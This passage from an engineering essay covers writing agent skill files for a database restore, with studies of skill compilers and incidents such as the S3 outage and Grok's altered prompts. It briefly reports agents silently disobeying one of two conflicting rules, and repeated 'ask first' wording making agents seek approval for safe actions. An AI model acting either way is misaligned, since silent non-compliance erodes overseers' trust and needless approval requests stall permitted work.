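*An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents tasks to do with the files, which neither of those studies did. It used the 87 tasks in SkillsBench, three models and three harnesses. On average, the skills helped in all nine combinations of model and harness, by 4.6 to 19.5 percentage points.

On 32 of the 87 tasks, however, the same skills helped some combinations and hurt others. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because each combination attempted each task only three times with the skills and three times without. If a skill were useless and every combination passed the task half the time, chance alone would produce at least one gain and one loss among the nine combinations about 95% of the time.

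The traces are more convincing. In one task the agent had to schedule exams and could use any method. The skills favoured integer programming, which means writing the problem as equations for a solver. DeepSeek-V4-Flash in the Codex harness passed all three runs without the skills, at least once by starting with a timetable and improving it bit by bit. With the skills, it ran out of time in all three. In one of these runs it corrected a mistake in its equations but kept debugging the search until time ran out. GPT-5.5, with the same skills and harness, passed every time. In one run its solver also failed, but it switched to a simpler method and checked the files before submitting them.

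The weaker model might not have failed if the procedure had included a line on when to give up on the solver. The recommended method was sound, but the model couldn't carry it out and kept trying.

A skill can also match the subject of a task and still leave the agent with most of the work. One task involved laboratory results in mixed units. The skill ranked most relevant converted medical units, but only if the agent already knew each value's unit, and working that out was a large part of the task. The second-ranked skill covered standardising units, removing incomplete rows and checking values against clinical ranges.

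Cheng and colleagues turned this observation into a score. They had a model break each task into basic operations and judge how well a skill supported each one:

match = (F + 0.5P − C) / N

N is the number of operations in the task. F is the number that the skill fully supports, P the number it partly supports, and C the number where it conflicts with the task's requirements. A skill that fully supports three of five operations, partly supports one and conflicts with one would score (3 + 0.5 − 1) / 5 = 0.5. Choosing skills by this score instead of by relevance raised the pass rate of the first choice by 4.35 to 5.80 percentage points. That is three or four more passes in 69 runs, on the same tasks that had suggested the idea, so the result is promising but needs testing on new tasks. An author can use the same method without a model by listing what the task requires and checking that each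 item has a step.

Telling the agent what each stage should produce seems to work better than giving it only the sequence of steps. On 41 tasks that came with at least three skills, Cheng and colleagues compared instructions that listed the skills in order with instructions that also set an objective for each stage. The objectives added three or four passes in 123 runs for each of the three combinations tested. Also specifying which files the agent must carry from one stage to the next added more passes for two combinations and made no difference for the third.

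In one of these tasks, the agent had to extract dates and totals from scanned receipts and put them in a spreadsheet. GPT-5.5 failed all nine runs under looser instructions, but it passed all three when it had to save the scanned text and then the extracted fields to files before building the spreadsheet. In one run it compared the fields with the saved text, extracted them again and rebuilt the spreadsheet from the corrected fields.

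From comparisons like these, Cheng and colleagues derived 17 recommendations for authors. The ones that bear most on the restore procedure are to:

- state when the skill does not apply
- explain which conditions justify each choice of method
- define what any alternative method must still achieve
- give a pass mark for each important check
- say which later changes make an earlier check invalid
- say what must change before a retry, and when to stop.

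A language model proposed the patterns behind these recommendations, and two of the researchers checked those patterns against traces. Nobody has tested the recommendations individually, so a team should treat them as sensible advice drawn from real failures.

### How much detail to give

Clear steps can still allow too little or too much freedom. Anthropic's *Skill authoring best practices* recommends matching the amount of freedom to how fragile the task is and how much it varies. The last column below applies this guidance to the restore procedure.

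| Freedom | When to use it | Anthropic's example | In a restore |
|---|---|---|---|
| High: general directions | Several approaches are valid and the choice depends on context | Reviewing code | Finding out why row counts differ |
| Medium: a template or an adjustable script | There is a preferred pattern, but some variation is acceptable | Generating a report | Counting the rows |
| Low: an exact command | Mistakes are easy, consistency is critical or the order is fixed | Running one database migration command with no added options | Running `restore.sh` |

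Anthropic compares the extremes to a narrow bridge between cliffs, which has one safe way across, and an open field, where many paths work. One procedure can contain both kinds of step, so it makes more sense to decide how tightly each step binds than to set one level for the whole file.

Three decades earlier, Degani and Wiener (1994), in *On the Design of Flight-Deck Procedures*, reached a similar position by observing airline crews, interviewing pilots and managers, and reading accident reports. They wrote that a procedure should specify six things: what the task is, when to do it, who does it, how, in what sequence, and what feedback shows that it is done. The restore procedure mostly covers the task and the sequence. For instance, it specifies no feedback that would show the agent whether the traffic switch in step 7 had worked.

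They also warned against "over-procedurization", which wastes the judgement of the person on the scene. Their example is a DC-10 that lost all its hydraulic systems, and therefore its flight controls, before crash-landing at Sioux City. When the captain asked for the procedure, the flight engineer replied, "There is none." The crew improvised a way to steer, and well over half the passengers survived.

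Between those extremes, Degani and Wiener leave room for what pilots call technique, meaning a pilot's own way of doing a task within the procedure. An airline will usually specify every action for shutting down an engine but leave pilots some choice in how they level off after a climb. Writing down every technique would make the manuals many times longer, and pilots would not follow them all anyway. One airline kept changing its procedure for setting a limit on how steeply the aircraft banks, and it seemed to pilots that every change of managers brought a new version. The airline eventually dropped the procedure and let pilots choose the setting.

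Their account adds two things to Anthropic's scale. One is that a technique can follow the procedure and still be a bad idea. A captain leaving Atlanta deleted the 250-knot speed limit from the flight computer to get a smoother acceleration at 10,000 feet, planning to keep to the limit himself. Then the crew hit turbulence and looked outside for the aircraft ahead. When the captain looked back at his instruments, he followed the computer's guidance out of habit, and the aircraft reached about 320 knots. Degani and Wiener conclude that technique has to fit the airline's general policies as well as the procedure, such as always keeping a backup in place. An agent that can choose its own method needs similar limits. It might count rows by any method, provided that it only reads data and doesn't slow down the live database.

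The other is that people who work together sometimes need a step done in a fixed way, even when the step isn't fragile. Standard procedures let two pilots who have never met fly together. Step 8 of the restore procedure, recording the outcome in the ticket, is very unlikely to damage a database however the agent does it. But the next engineer will want to find the backup's name, the time and the result in the usual place, so a strict template is worth using for that step.

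The comparison with pilots has a limit. An airline trains and examines its pilots, so it has a good idea of what it can leave out of the manual. A team writing for an agent knows less about it, and the agent changes whenever the vendor releases a new model.

The right level of detail also depends on what information the reader has when opening the page. GitLab used to write one runbook per service, but decided to move to one playbook per alert because an engineer who has just been woken up has an alert to deal with. Each playbook should cover what the alert means, how to check that it is accurate, what to try and when to escalate. Alerts whose names differ only in the ending, such as those for a delayed backup and a failed backup, share a playbook that explains the difference.

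GitLab wants as much detail as possible in the troubleshooting steps, but Rees complains that too much detail makes playbooks hard to maintain and search. Dividing the text by alert partly resolves this disagreement, because each reader opens only the page that applies, but somebody still has to maintain every page. GitLab expects the change to speed up first responses but gives no measurements. Skill files can similarly be organised around the requests an agent will receive. A skill called `restore-database` is easier to choose and quicker to read than one called `databases` that covers everything the team knows.

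Rees adds that a playbook for a service's customers needs different background from one for its owners, because customers can easily cause themselves problems if they don't know a caveat that the owners take for granted. An agent is more like a customer than an owner in this respect.

### Shorter prompts for stronger models

The instructions an agent needs have changed quickly. In July 2026 the software developer Simon Willison published *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, an interview with Cat Wu and Thariq Shihipar, who work on Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. They said they had cut the product's system prompt by about 80% for their strongest models, then Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Older models kept the full prompt, and the team now writes different prompts for different models.

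Much of what the team removed was examples. Shihipar said earlier models needed many of them, but newer models came up with better ideas than the examples contained. The team also removed many prohibitions. A "do not" in the system prompt strongly affects the model and confuses it when a skill or a user later asks for something the prompt forbids.

Wu's example of a bad instruction was to "always verify" changes to a user interface. If a user asks for a quick fix to one word on a button, starting the whole application to look at the button may waste time. She described such instructions as about 90% true, but the model receives a system prompt in every case, including the 10% where the instruction doesn't hold.

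The team replaced the rule with an explanation that testing the server alone usually doesn't show what users will experience, so the agent should run the application for larger changes. Softening an absolute rule can easily make it vague, and Wu then criticised her own revision for not saying what counts as a large change. Mao's labellers would probably have marked "larger changes" as a condition that nobody can measure.

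A strong model can handle this vagueness if the procedure explains the reason for the rule. A weaker one may need a list of cases, such as "run the application if you changed the layout, navigation or a form". Anthropic similarly advises testing skills with every model that will use them, since a file with enough detail for Opus may have too little for Haiku, a smaller and cheaper model.

Wu and Shihipar gave no test scores in the interview, though they said the cut had taken many evaluations. OpenAI reports in *Using GPT-5.6* that leaner system prompts raised scores by roughly 10–15% in a sample of its own coding tests, while using 41–66% fewer tokens. It calls these ranges directional and doesn't separate the effect of removing examples from that of removing repeated instructions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* gives an explanation much like Shihipar's. Older prompts often spell out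 too much of the process because older models needed help to stay on track, and with a newer model this detail can narrow the search for a solution or make the answers mechanical.

Not every procedure can be cut by 80%. The Claude Code prompt gives general guidance on programming, which becomes less necessary as models improve. A better model still has to be told which server is live and who has to approve a restore. OpenAI still advises developers to supply background on their field, hard constraints, limits on what the agent may do without approval, and criteria for success. It also advises keeping examples that encode a requirement or correct a measured failure.

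Each rule should appear only once. OpenAI warns that repeating phrases such as "ask first" can make the model request approval for safe actions it was expected to take. If an author worried about step 4 of the restore procedure adds a reminder to all the other steps, the agent could start asking permission to read the manifest. An engineer who gets eight requests per restore will soon approve them without looking.

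Absolute wording is safe when the rule has no exceptions, which is much easier to ensure in a skill than in a system prompt. "Always take a snapshot before running `restore.sh`" covers one script in one kind of task. But "Never overwrite production data" in a system prompt applies to everything the agent does, so it contradicts the restore procedure. The agent has to disobey one of them, and the tests by Laddha and colleagues suggest that it probably won't mention the conflict. It would be better to write "Overwrite production data only when a skill calls for it and the on-call engineer has approved", which is just as firm and still holds during a restore.

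A team that uses several models could keep a version of each skill for each model, as the Claude Code team does with its system prompt. But then somebody has to make every correction in each version, and the versions will probably diverge. Anthropic suggests aiming for one text that works for all the models. For a risky procedure, the conditions, expected results and stopping points should be the same for every model. Only the explanation of how to do each step needs to vary, and it can go in a separate file that a strong model can skip.

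### Two steps rewritten

Two steps of the restore procedure call for a check without saying how to judge the result. They are step 2, "Check that the backup is complete", and step 6, "Compare row counts with the backup's manifest". A tighter version might look like this:

```markdown
2. Check that the backup is complete.
   - When: the ticket names a database and a restore time.
     Use the latest backup taken at or before that time.
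   - Do: compare the backup's files with its `manifest.json`.
   - Expect: every listed file is present, and its size and
     checksum match.
   - Stop if: a file is missing or different, or there is no
     manifest. Do not switch to an older backup. List the
     problems in the ticket and page the on-call engineer.
```

6. Compare row counts with the backup's manifest.
   - When: `restore.sh` has finished without an error, and
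     before any traffic reaches the restored database.
   - Do: count the rows in every restored table. Use any
     method that only reads data.
   - Expect: every count equals the count in the manifest.
   - Stop if: the script failed, a count differs, or the
     manifest has no counts. Do not go on to step 7. Put both
     sets of counts in the ticket and page the on-call engineer.
```

A checksum is a short code computed from a file's contents, so a damaged file will almost certainly have a different one. If "complete" means that the checksums match, the agent can test for it and a reviewer can look for the comparison in the trace.

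The stopping points matter most where the obvious next move is a bad one. An agent that finds a damaged backup may well try the one from the night before, which would restore the database but lose a day of orders. A person should make that decision. Step 6 tells the agent to stop if the counts are missing because the manifest in the new backup format, described in the first section, no longer lists rows. With the old wording, an agent might have skipped the comparison and carried on. Now it stops, and the team finds out that the procedure is out of date.

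The new steps specify the required results but leave most of the method to the agent. It can count rows with one query or fifty, but it can't decide that a small difference is acceptable. Requiring an exact match in step 6 is reasonable because nobody is using the restored copy yet, so the counts shouldn't change.

The strict version turns two lines into about twenty, and giving all eight steps the same treatment would make the file tedious to read and maintain. Step 1 is already clear enough, apart from what to do when the ticket is incomplete. The strict version will also wake people up unnecessarily if the manifest has harmless quirks. If the manifest always leaves out one temporary table, the author should name that table as an exception in step 6 rather than change "equals" to "roughly equals".

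## Which steps to move from prose into code

Once an author has rewritten a step as tightly as step 2 or step 6 of the restore procedure, a script could do most of it. The team then has to decide which steps to leave as text for a model to read.

### The case for automation and the objection

Site reliability engineers call the work they want to hand to software "toil". Google's *Eliminating Toil* defines it as work tied to running a service that tends to be manual, repetitive and of no lasting value. If a machine could do a task as well as a person, or a better design would make it unnecessary, the task is toil. Google Cloud gives copying and pasting commands from a playbook as an example. A follow-up chapter with the same title describes instructions such as "log in to X, execute this command" as "essentially pseudocode", an informal draft of a program.

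The main benefit of automating such steps is consistency. Google argues that nobody performs the same action hundreds of times in exactly the same way, and that the variation causes mistakes. Automation can also be much faster. Google's advertising databases once took 30 to 90 minutes to switch from a main copy to a standby. A program called Decider did it in under 30 seconds 95% of the time.

A step that needs judgement today may not need it after a redesign. Google warns that engineers sometimes face complex decisions several times a day only because someone designed the service badly. If an engineer has to judge whether a backup is complete because the backup system writes no checksums, the team should add checksums.

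Part of this argument is about people, since toil bores engineers and holds back their careers. The case for consistency also applies to agents, which can act differently on every run. Agents also spend tokens rereading the procedure and working out the same commands each time.

The objection is that automation hides the procedure from whoever has to step in when it fails. Bainbridge made this argument about industrial plants and aircraft in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate what they can and leave operators with an arbitrary collection of other tasks. Operators get out of practice, yet have to take over when something has gone wrong and the job is harder than usual. They also lack a feel for the current state of the process. Manual operators sometimes came in up to half an hour before taking control to develop that feel.

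The same thing happens in computer operations. ACM Queue describes an on-call engineer who is looking into an alarming dip in traffic when she finds a reference to a repair script she has never heard of. She can't reach her backup or her tech lead.

An agent can lack context just as a human operator can, though it doesn't get out of practice. If a script calls a model only when the row counts differ, the model won't have the ticket's request or the results of earlier checks unless the script passes them on. Bainbridge advises that automatic systems "should fail obviously", and that operators should keep practising, on a simulator if necessary. For the restore, that means the script reports each step as it runs, and an engineer occasionally restores a test database by hand.

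### The S3 outage and limits in the tool

Code doesn't protect against a wrong input. On 28 February 2017, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption*, engineers were investigating a slow billing system for S3, Amazon's storage service, in Northern Virginia. An authorised team member "using an established playbook" ran a command to remove a few servers. One input was wrong, so the command removed more servers than intended, including some that supported two other subsystems. The index subsystem records where every stored object is, and S3 can't read or write without it. The other subsystem allocates space for new objects.

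Both subsystems had lost so much capacity that they needed a full restart. AWS hadn't completely restarted either of them in its larger regions for many years, and S3 had grown enormously in the meantime, so the restart took longer than expected. S3 was working normally again at 1:54 p.m., more than four hours after the command. For the first two hours AWS couldn't update the status of individual services on its public dashboard, because the dashboard's administration console depended on S3.

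AWS changed the tool so that it removes capacity more slowly and blocks any removal that would take a subsystem below its minimum capacity. It also began auditing its other operational tools for similar checks. It listed no change to the playbook, though it may have made one. Turning the playbook into a script might not have helped, since a script given the same input would have removed the same servers.

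A check like this is a tool-enforced limit. The tool blocks a harmful action whoever requests it, including a tired engineer or an agent that has misread a skill file. Setting the limit requires knowing which results are unacceptable, but not which input is correct. Bainbridge similarly wrote that, unless operations must follow a specific sequence, checks should be made on the effects of actions, because this makes no assumption about how the operator achieves them.

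Google's data centres needed limits too. A hurried technician once started diverting traffic at the same time from every network card awaiting repair, and the congestion affected users. For its next generation of network equipment, Google capped the number of links and devices that repairs could affect. It meant the caps to be temporary, but kept them because they also revealed unusual repair rates caused by power cuts and software bugs.

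Limits on quantity help even when nobody has foreseen the particular mistake. Google once set up a large storage cluster so that it did not use the first disk in each machine. A year later, automation treated machines with an unused first disk as empty and wiped the whole cluster. Google had other live copies of the data. A cap on how many machines the automation could wipe in an hour would have limited the damage.

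A limit is no use if an agent can bypass it. An agent with the database password and a command line can restore a database without running `restore.sh`. Google had a similar problem with its engineers, many of whom needed full administrator access to do their jobs. It replaced direct logins with servers that accept specific requests, check permissions and log every call. A harness can do the same by holding the password and giving the agent only the restricted tools.

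### How SIGIL compiles a skill

A limit can block a bad action, but it can't make an agent carry out every required step. Dantanarayana, Kashmira and colleagues (2026), in *SIGIL*, address this by turning the skill into a program that runs the steps and calls a model only where the text leaves something to judgement. Their compiler, also called SIGIL, works in five stages:

1. A model reads the skill and its attachments and lists the requirements. For each one it records the source passage, any conditions, and whether the action is required, optional or forbidden. It also matches the tools in the text to working code.
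2. A model acting as critic compares the list with the skill and sends back anything missing.
3. The compiling model expresses the requirements in 13 basic instructions. `SELECT`, for example, asks a model to choose from fixed options, `OBSERVE` fetches a value from outside, `ACT` changes something outside, and `DELEGATE` gives an agent a task whose internal steps the skill leaves open. The result is a graph showing which instruction follows which and what data passes between them.
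4. SIGIL checks the graph for unmet requirements, missing tools and mismatched data. It repairs simple faults itself and returns the others to the model. If errors remain after a set number of attempts, compilation fails.
5. Fixed rules translate the graph into a program, with no further model calls.

One of the test skills covers HIPAA, the American law on health privacy. It forbids sending protected health information (PHI) to an outside company before checking for a business associate agreement (BAA), a contract on how the company will handle the data. In simplified form, the compiled version is:

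```text
SELECT(input; {PHI, NOT_PHI}) → phi_status
if phi_status is PHI:
    OBSERVE(agreement registry) → baa_status
    BRANCH(baa_status):
        valid     → ACT(payload; ThirdPartyService)
        otherwise → RETURN(blocked)
```

The model decides whether the input contains health information, and the program does the rest. If the model answers "PHI", the program lets nothing leave without a valid agreement. But if the model wrongly answers "NOT_PHI", the program doesn't check for one.

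Dantanarayana and colleagues tested SIGIL on 11 public skills for work such as privacy compliance and clinical reports, where skipping a step is an error even if the result looks fine. Four models attempted three tasks per skill, three times each. The adherence score for a run is

adherence = requirements satisfied / requirements that apply

and breaking a required order fails every requirement attached to it. Agents reading the original skill files averaged between 26.2% and 54.0%, depending on the model. With programs compiled by Claude Opus 5, all four models averaged 100%. Programs compiled by two other models scored between 96.4% and 100%.

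Improving the wording helped much less. An automatic optimiser called GEPA revised the skills over 45 trials to maximise the adherence score, and raised GPT-4o's average from 32.6% to 37.2%. A newer model might respond better to the revised text.

A perfect average is a little suspicious, because it means that Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, didn't fail a single requirement in 99 runs. Opus had built only 83.7% of the requirements into the structure of the programs, and some of those were model calls that could have returned wrong answers. The rest were still instructions for the model to follow. GPT-5 judged every run and could see the program as well as the trace, so it may have been generous when the program prescribed a step but the model did it badly. The improvement is probably still large, because a program can prevent steps from being skipped or done out of order.

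Averaged over all 87 SkillsBench tasks, compiled skills also raised the share of checks passed, by 35.7 percentage points for GPT-4o, 34.1 for Llama-3.1-8B, 20.8 for Claude Opus 5 and 3.5 for GLM-5.2. Opus had compiled all the programs, so the weaker models may have benefited from its reading of the skills, but that wouldn't explain why Opus itself improved.

On the 11 compliance skills, each model call used one-sixth to one-quarter as many tokens, mainly because the program supplied only what the step needed. Total token use, excluding compilation, fell by 21–45% for three of the models. Llama-3.1-8B used 2.13 times as many tokens as before because it had previously stopped before finishing the procedure.

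### The Agent Instruction Protocol

The Agent Instruction Protocol, described in *AIP* (Blumenfeld and Webber, 2026), also has a model convert a skill into a graph. Each step has named inputs and outputs and is either a script or a prose description. The agent reads this graph instead of the original text, but it still controls execution, so nothing forces it to follow the order.

The study tested 27 SkillsBench tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.6, five times each. Compiling the skills raised the pass rate from 53.3% to 67.4% and the mean reward, which gives partial credit on some tasks, from 0.599 to 0.705. Scores rose on 12 tasks, fell on two and stayed the same on 13.

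Since nothing enforces the order, much of the gain probably comes from the scripts. On a task about detecting intruders in network traffic, Sonnet passed two of five runs with the original skill and all five with the compiled one, in less than half the time. Blumenfeld and Webber say they can't yet separate the graph's effect from the scripts' effect, and they plan to test the same scripts with ordinary prose. If that combination does as well as the compiled skills, a team could get most of the benefit by adding scripts to a normal skill file. Doing so would probably also use less context, since compiling raised the average combined length of the main skill files loaded for a task from 4,860 tokens to 8,669.

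### Translation errors and who catches them

A compiler that misreads a skill can repeat the mistake in every run. An early version of AIP produced a script for writing job offers that looked up `RELOCATION` in a template where the field was called `RELOCATION_PACKAGE`. The script failed all five runs, while agents using the original prose passed all five. Another compiled skill included a routing script of about 1,146 lines, which used up the available time in three of five runs.

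Blumenfeld and Webber traced both faults to the scripts responsible, changed the compiler's instructions and recompiled. The job-offer skill then passed every run, and the routing skill's reward rose from 0.40 to 0.60. Tracing a fault to a script is much easier than working out which sentence misled an agent. But both tasks are among the 27 in the main result, and the original skills had no similar repairs. With the two tasks' scores from before the repairs, the overall gain would be about 0.06 instead of 0.11.

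SIGIL can leave out requirements. GPT-5.6-Sol lost 2.5% of them when it compiled the 11 skills, although the other two compiling models kept them all. SIGIL's critic is also a model and could misread a passage in the same way as the compiler. Dantanarayana and colleagues say that passing the checks doesn't prove that the compiler understood the skill.

A person therefore has to review the compiled form, preferably someone who knows the procedure. They don't need to read the program line by line, because SIGIL links each requirement to the passage it came from. The researchers had experts check the separate lists of requirements used for scoring, and a reviewer could ask the same questions here: which passage supports the requirement, whether it is mandatory or only recommended, whether a condition or exception is missing, and whether the text requires this order.

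The team that owns the procedure should also own the program. At Google, teams once handed the automation for setting up their services to a separate group. Systems kept changing, the people who ran into the bugs no longer knew the services well, and the automation began to miss steps. It became reliable again after each team took back responsibility for its own part.

When the prose and the program differ, the program determines what happens, but the on-call engineer may still be reading the prose. Suppose step 6 of the restore procedure is to stop if the manifest has no row counts, but the program treats missing counts as a match. The engineer would then wrongly expect the restore to stop when the counts are missing.

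The team should stop using the program for that step until it decides which version is right. If the program is right, someone should correct the prose and recompile. Blumenfeld and Webber suggest that agents could repair compiled skills directly, which would be quicker but would leave the original text wrong.

### Sorting the restore procedure

An eight-step procedure hardly needs a compiler. A team can write a few scripts and limits by hand and leave the remaining decisions in prose.

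| Step | Where it belongs | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Confirm the database and time | Model judgement, then code | A ticket may say "before last night's release". The model turns this into a database name and a time, and code checks that a suitable backup exists |
| 2. Check the backup | Code | Comparing files with a manifest requires no interpretation |
| 3. Take a snapshot | Code | The action never varies, and skipping it has no visible effect on a good day |
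| 4. Get approval | Tool-enforced limit | The engineer decides. The tool refuses to restore without an approval naming this database and this backup |
| 5. Run the restore script | Code | The script takes its inputs from the approval, so nobody types them again |
| 6. Compare row counts | Code, then model judgement if they differ | Counting is mechanical, but finding the cause of a difference is not |
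| 7. Switch traffic | Tool-enforced limit | A mistake here reaches users. The tool refuses unless the counts matched, and it switches one database at a time |
| 8. Record the outcome | Code, with a note from the model | Code fills in the backup, times and counts, and the model explains anything unusual |

Step 5 resembles the S3 command most closely. If the agent typed the database name itself, it could get approval for one database and overwrite another.

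Step 1 needs a model because a script would accept any ticket with a database and a time in it, including the auditor's request for a copy of last Tuesday's data. In step 6 the model has a lot of freedom to investigate a difference, but the limit on step 7 prevents it from deciding that the difference doesn't matter.

The records used to enforce the limits need to be stored somewhere that stays available during a failure. If the approvals are in the database that has failed, nobody can approve its restoration, much as AWS couldn't update its status dashboard while S3 was down.

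The skill file should still list all eight steps, and the scripts should print the same step numbers as they run. An engineer who takes over at step 6 can then see that a snapshot exists and where to find it.

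## Controlling changes to the text

The restore procedure now consists of a skill file, several scripts and limits built into the tools. Someone can change any of these without touching the others, and the agent may then behave differently. The model and the harness change too, often on a schedule the team doesn't control.

### What to version together

If a restore goes wrong, the team will want to run it again under the same conditions, so it needs a record of the procedure's text, its attached files, the model, the harness and the tools. Even then, the agent may act differently, because models usually choose their output partly at random. If the conditions have changed as well, the second run is hard to interpret.

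The harness is easy to overlook, and users who notice that an agent has got worse after an update tend to blame the model. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) kept the model fixed and ran 35 successive releases of one harness, Qwen Code, on the same 50 programming tasks. The share of tasks solved did not improve significantly, but later releases used nearly twice as many tokens and tool calls. The five harness projects in the study averaged between 1.5 and 18 releases a week, so a team that always runs the newest release could have a different harness every day.

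In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026), switching harness moved the pass rate by up to 8 percentage points, and upgrading the model moved it by 4 to 10. The comparison used only 50 tasks, so differences of that size could be noise. One harness also used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as another, a difference much harder to attribute to chance.

Skills also tend to change along with the files around them. In *Agent Skill Evolution*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the history of 3,159 public skills from their commits, the sets of changes that the version-control program Git saves together. Of the commits that revised a skill, 29% also changed a file that configures the harness, compared with 10% of other commits in the same repositories. Much of that gap exists because skill commits are larger. Among commits of similar size, the figures were 23.0% and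 18.5%. The link with a skill's own scripts and reference files was much stronger, with skill commits changing those files more often than similar commits by 25 percentage points.

For the restore procedure, the harness could save a record like this at the start of each run:

```yaml
procedure: restore-database
commit: 4f1c9e2
approved-by: database-team
model: example-model-2026-11-03
harness: example-harness 3.8.1
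system-prompt: sha256:9b0d61...
tools: backup-cli 2.4.0, traffic-switch 1.9.2
```

The commit identifier covers both the skill file and `restore.sh` if the team keeps them in the same repository. The dated model name refers to one fixed release instead of whichever is newest. The `sha256` value is a checksum of the whole system prompt, so it changes if anyone edits a single character.

Even this record can be incomplete. Willison (2026), in *55 posts tagged "system-prompts"*, describes asking GPT-5 for the date through OpenAI's API. The model gave the correct date even when he supplied a system prompt that didn't mention it. OpenAI was apparently adding hidden text, which developers can't put under version control because they can't see it.

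### What the skill format leaves out

The version number in the restore file is optional, and the Agent Skills standard doesn't define when it should change. The standard's official validator checks only the fields at the top of the file, so an author could delete step 3 and leave the version at 1.0, and the file would still pass. The format also has no dedicated field for the models the author tested, the other skills this one needs, or the person who approves changes.

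Ordinary software partly solves this problem with a lockfile, which lists the exact version of every installed component. *Skills Are Not Islands* (2026) reports that existing tools for installing skills lack a systematic way to manage dependencies, and recommends that developers keep something like a lockfile themselves. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) presents a lockfile that covers three skills and includes their dependencies and a check for tampering. A list of skills would still not record a change of model, though. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) proposes that each skill declare its compatible models and the tools it can call, and that the agent's software enforce this declaration when it loads the skill.

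The history of changes belongs outside `SKILL.md`, because the agent would otherwise read it on every run. Zhang and colleagues count a changelog inside a skill file as a defect. Git already keeps a history, and an author can explain the changes in a separate file. GW OSPO's *Skills are infrastructure, and a new open-source artifact class* (2026), from the open-source office at George Washington University, describes how Duncan Brown adapted a scientific writing skill for physicists and recorded the design and changes in a file called HISTORY.md.

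### The length limit in Claude Code

In spring 2026, Anthropic was preparing Claude Code for the new Claude Opus 4.7, which tended to write too much. One remedy was a system prompt line that limited text between tool calls to 25 words, and final responses to 100 words unless the task required more. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, several weeks of internal testing showed no loss of quality. The company released the line with the model on 16 April.

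While investigating complaints that Claude had got worse, Anthropic staff ran ablations, in which they removed lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each. They used a broader set of evaluations than before, and one showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the line on 20 April, four days after releasing it.

Anthropic had tested the change, but its tests weren't broad enough, and a drop that small takes many runs to detect. It also gave the line to Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, which didn't need the limit because they were less wordy than Opus 4.7.

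Anthropic might well have taken longer to find the problem with the length limit if two earlier changes hadn't already drawn complaints. On 4 March it had lowered the default amount of reasoning, and on 26 March it had released a change with a bug that made Claude keep discarding its earlier reasoning in some sessions. The three changes affected different users at different times, so they looked like a general, inconsistent decline. Anthropic's own use of the product and its evaluations didn't reproduce the problems at first.

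The company promised to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to the system prompt, to continue the ablations, and to restrict model-specific changes to the model they target. It also promised to have more staff use the same build as the public, and to require a waiting period and gradual release for any change that might trade away intelligence. By July the system prompt also had a code owner who has to approve every change, Wu and Shihipar told Willison, though they didn't say when this began. Wu said the team still isn't completely confident that a given edit improves the product.

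### Two failures in Grok's prompt

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to posts on the social network X. On 14 May 2025 it began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, including one about how often HBO had renamed its streaming service. xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to the bot's prompt at about 3:15 that morning, directing the bot to give a specific response on a political topic. The company also admitted that the change had bypassed its review process. Its full statement appears in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*.

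xAI had a rule requiring review but evidently no reliable way to enforce it. The same thing had happened three months before. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* recalls that in February an employee had made an unapproved edit, after which Grok briefly censored sources that accused Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. After the May incident, xAI promised extra checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, a monitoring team working around the clock, and publication of its system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code.

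None of this prevented the next failure, which began late on 7 July, when xAI updated some code that fed into the bot and the update added old instructions that the company had stopped using. Grok posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot. After running ablations, xAI blamed three of the old lines, which told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone of the post, and to reply in an engaging way, like a human. Following these lines in a thread full of extremist posts led Grok to write extremist replies of its own.

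According to xAI's full statement, reproduced on the Dutch web page *Groks instructies*, the company normally evaluated each new model before connecting it to the bot, then tested the two together with the bot's own system prompt. But the July change was in neither the model nor the approved prompt. Nobody had deleted the old instructions, and xAI apparently did not compare the text reaching the model with the text it had approved.

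Publishing the prompts didn't help either. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison pointed out that the line about political correctness was missing from the published history, which xAI updated by hand. He recommended publishing each prompt automatically when it goes into use. He had first guessed that two other lines, both in the published prompt, were the cause. He also relayed the developer Ian Bicking's doubt that a prompt alone could explain the behaviour, since a similar edit wouldn't push other models into racism. If Bicking is right, the old lines set off a problem that was already in the model.

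xAI deleted the old instructions, rebuilt the surrounding system, and tested it on simulations of the posts that had triggered the replies. It said that it had also added monitoring and pre-release checks. It still publishes more than most of its competitors. When the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) compared eight AI companies that November, only xAI and Anthropic published the system prompts of their main chatbots.

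### Approval and review

Most instruction files have an owner in practice. *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* (2026) covers the standing instructions that code repositories keep for agents, in files such as AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md. On average, one person made 89% to 96% of the edits to a file, depending on its type. Yet ownership was among the topics that appeared least often in the files. When the main editor leaves, their successor may not know whom to ask about a line.

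The restore procedure should name an owner on the database team. The repository should block any change the owner hasn't approved, and the harness should load the skill only from the approved copy. If engineers can edit the live file directly, they can bypass approval, as happened at xAI in May. The owner should be a person, because agents now write many of the changes. Wang and colleagues found the signature of an AI agent or bot on 37.6% of the commits that revised skills.

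A reviewer normally reads the difference between two versions, with added and deleted lines marked. Wang and colleagues also measured how much such lines matter. They took rules that authors had added to real skills, wrote requests that called for those rules, and gave models either the old or the new version of the skill. Across 16 open-weight models, the new version raised compliance with the added rule by 41 percentage points. In the four models they examined more closely, adding only the rule's line to the old version produced about two-thirds of the effect. Revisions to only the prose or examples changed compliance with a skill's existing rules by less than 2 points.

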